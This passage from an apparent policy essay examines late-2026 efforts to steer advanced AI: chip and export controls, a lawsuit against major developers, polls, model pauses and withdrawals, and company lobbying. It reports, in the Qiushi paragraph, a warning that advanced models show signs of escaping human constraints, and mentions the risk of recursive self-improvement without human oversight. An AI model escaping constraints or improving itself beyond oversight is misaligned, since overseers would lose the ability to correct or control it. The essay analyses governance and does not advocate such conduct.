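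That is a forecast, and smuggling may weaken the effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December that he now believed smugglers were bringing computers with the company's chips into China. But even perfect controls would mainly change who makes progress. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips that Chinese labs cannot use, so the world may do just as much AI research as before. Chip controls slow AI overall only if the countries that keep the chips use their lead to be more careful.

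American leaders have not promised to do that. In early November, Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Vinge had argued that this kind of rivalry would undermine attempts to restrain AI. Later that month, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers companies that install restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app, and that it exempts technology already released as open source. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance. These rules give Beijing some control over exports of Chinese AI, but they do not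 limit how capable that AI becomes.

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle.

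An essay is not a binding commitment, and each government could cite the other's warnings as a reason to get ahead. Still, two rivals can sustain a pause more easily when both think racing is dangerous. It was harder to argue before this autumn that Chinese officials took the danger seriously.

### A lawsuit and some opinion polls

On 12 November, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

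The case had changed nothing by early December. The plaintiffs are trying to use laws written for ordinary business disputes for a much larger purpose. A court could order a company to compensate a customer it misled, but the plaintiffs want the court to prevent a disaster whose likelihood experts dispute. If they won, the order would bind five of the largest developers but no lab in China. Even so, the companies would find it awkward to argue that the danger is imaginary.

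Most Americans would probably sympathise with the aim. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Polls like these don't measure how much people would give up to slow AI down. Someone can think AI is moving too fast, yet use a chatbot every day and vote based on food prices. Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries and found those in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. A worldwide halt would therefore need support in places where many people are excited about AI.

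### Which choices have people made?

| Attempt | Choice it concerns | What had changed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | When | No leading lab announced a pause |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Whether, until conditions are met | No major government had adopted the ban |
| OpenAI's training pause | When | Some work stopped for a time |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Form, and when | A later model came out in November |
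| Anthropic's threshold | Order: safeguards before more powerful AI | The company declared it met and continued |
| Limits based on perplexity | Order: monitoring before more powerful AI | Labs were still debating the measure |
| American review before release | When, and possibly form | Officials saw some models early |
| Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable | When | Users lost access for 19 days |
| American chip controls | When, for Chinese labs | Access became harder |
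| Chinese export controls | Form: how companies may supply AI abroad | Exporters had to register |
| Lawsuit against five developers | Whether | The court had not decided |

No attempt to control whether anyone builds superintelligence has taken effect. Other attempts to direct AI have worked, but mostly by delaying a particular model or making it harder for particular people to get. They show that companies and governments can hold back a product, which is more than a strict determinist would expect, but its successor usually arrived soon afterwards.

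The choice that could still change the most is whether better safety methods or automated AI research comes first. Altman, Brockman and Kaplan all want the safety methods before AI research runs without people, and Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Yet in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI made an automated AI researcher one of its three main goals, partly because it thinks people will need AI's help to solve alignment in time. The same document calls for an international organisation able to slow development when necessary. OpenAI is therefore building a system that could drive an intelligence explosion while asking others to help create a way to slow it, and no one has agreed to delay that system.

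People have more say over what AI is used for. A short essay from the Hoover Institution argues that AI's meaning will depend on the uses people design, and that "we are still driving the story". This is convincing for a hospital choosing how its doctors use AI, but less so for systems used mainly to build better systems, because only a few companies decide how to use those.

### A few people or many?

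A small number of executives and officials made most of the decisions in the table. Lehane concedes that the leading labs "largely set their own rules" for the gravest risks. OpenAI's managers cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after reading test results that outsiders could not examine in full, and they could have released it instead. Their decision may well have been right, but it was a company directing the technology, and the same few people could decide differently next time.

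The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is a harder case. The decision had some democratic authority, because voters elected the president and Congress had given the Commerce Department its power over exports. But citizens and most of their representatives cannot correct a policy whose terms they are not allowed to read.

Ordinary legislation is arguably a better example of collective direction. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are modest, but legislators debated them in public and can amend them. Congress had passed no comparable national law by early December, although Lehane had asked it in September to make safety requirements mandatory. OpenAI also backed four more California bills that month, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

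The companies are trying to shape such laws as well as obey them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, the political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Seven months later, he co-wrote the proposal for limits on superintelligence. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite some of the wording about state laws.

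These companies may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that burdens their rivals more than themselves. Legislators also need information the companies have about their models, so excluding the companies would make the laws worse. Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest by funding independent testers and giving them a legal right to see the evidence, instead of relying on what each company chooses to publish.

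Altman and Brockman accept that society, not OpenAI, must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They have proposed a number that labs could measure, but no vote, legislature or treaty for society to choose that number.
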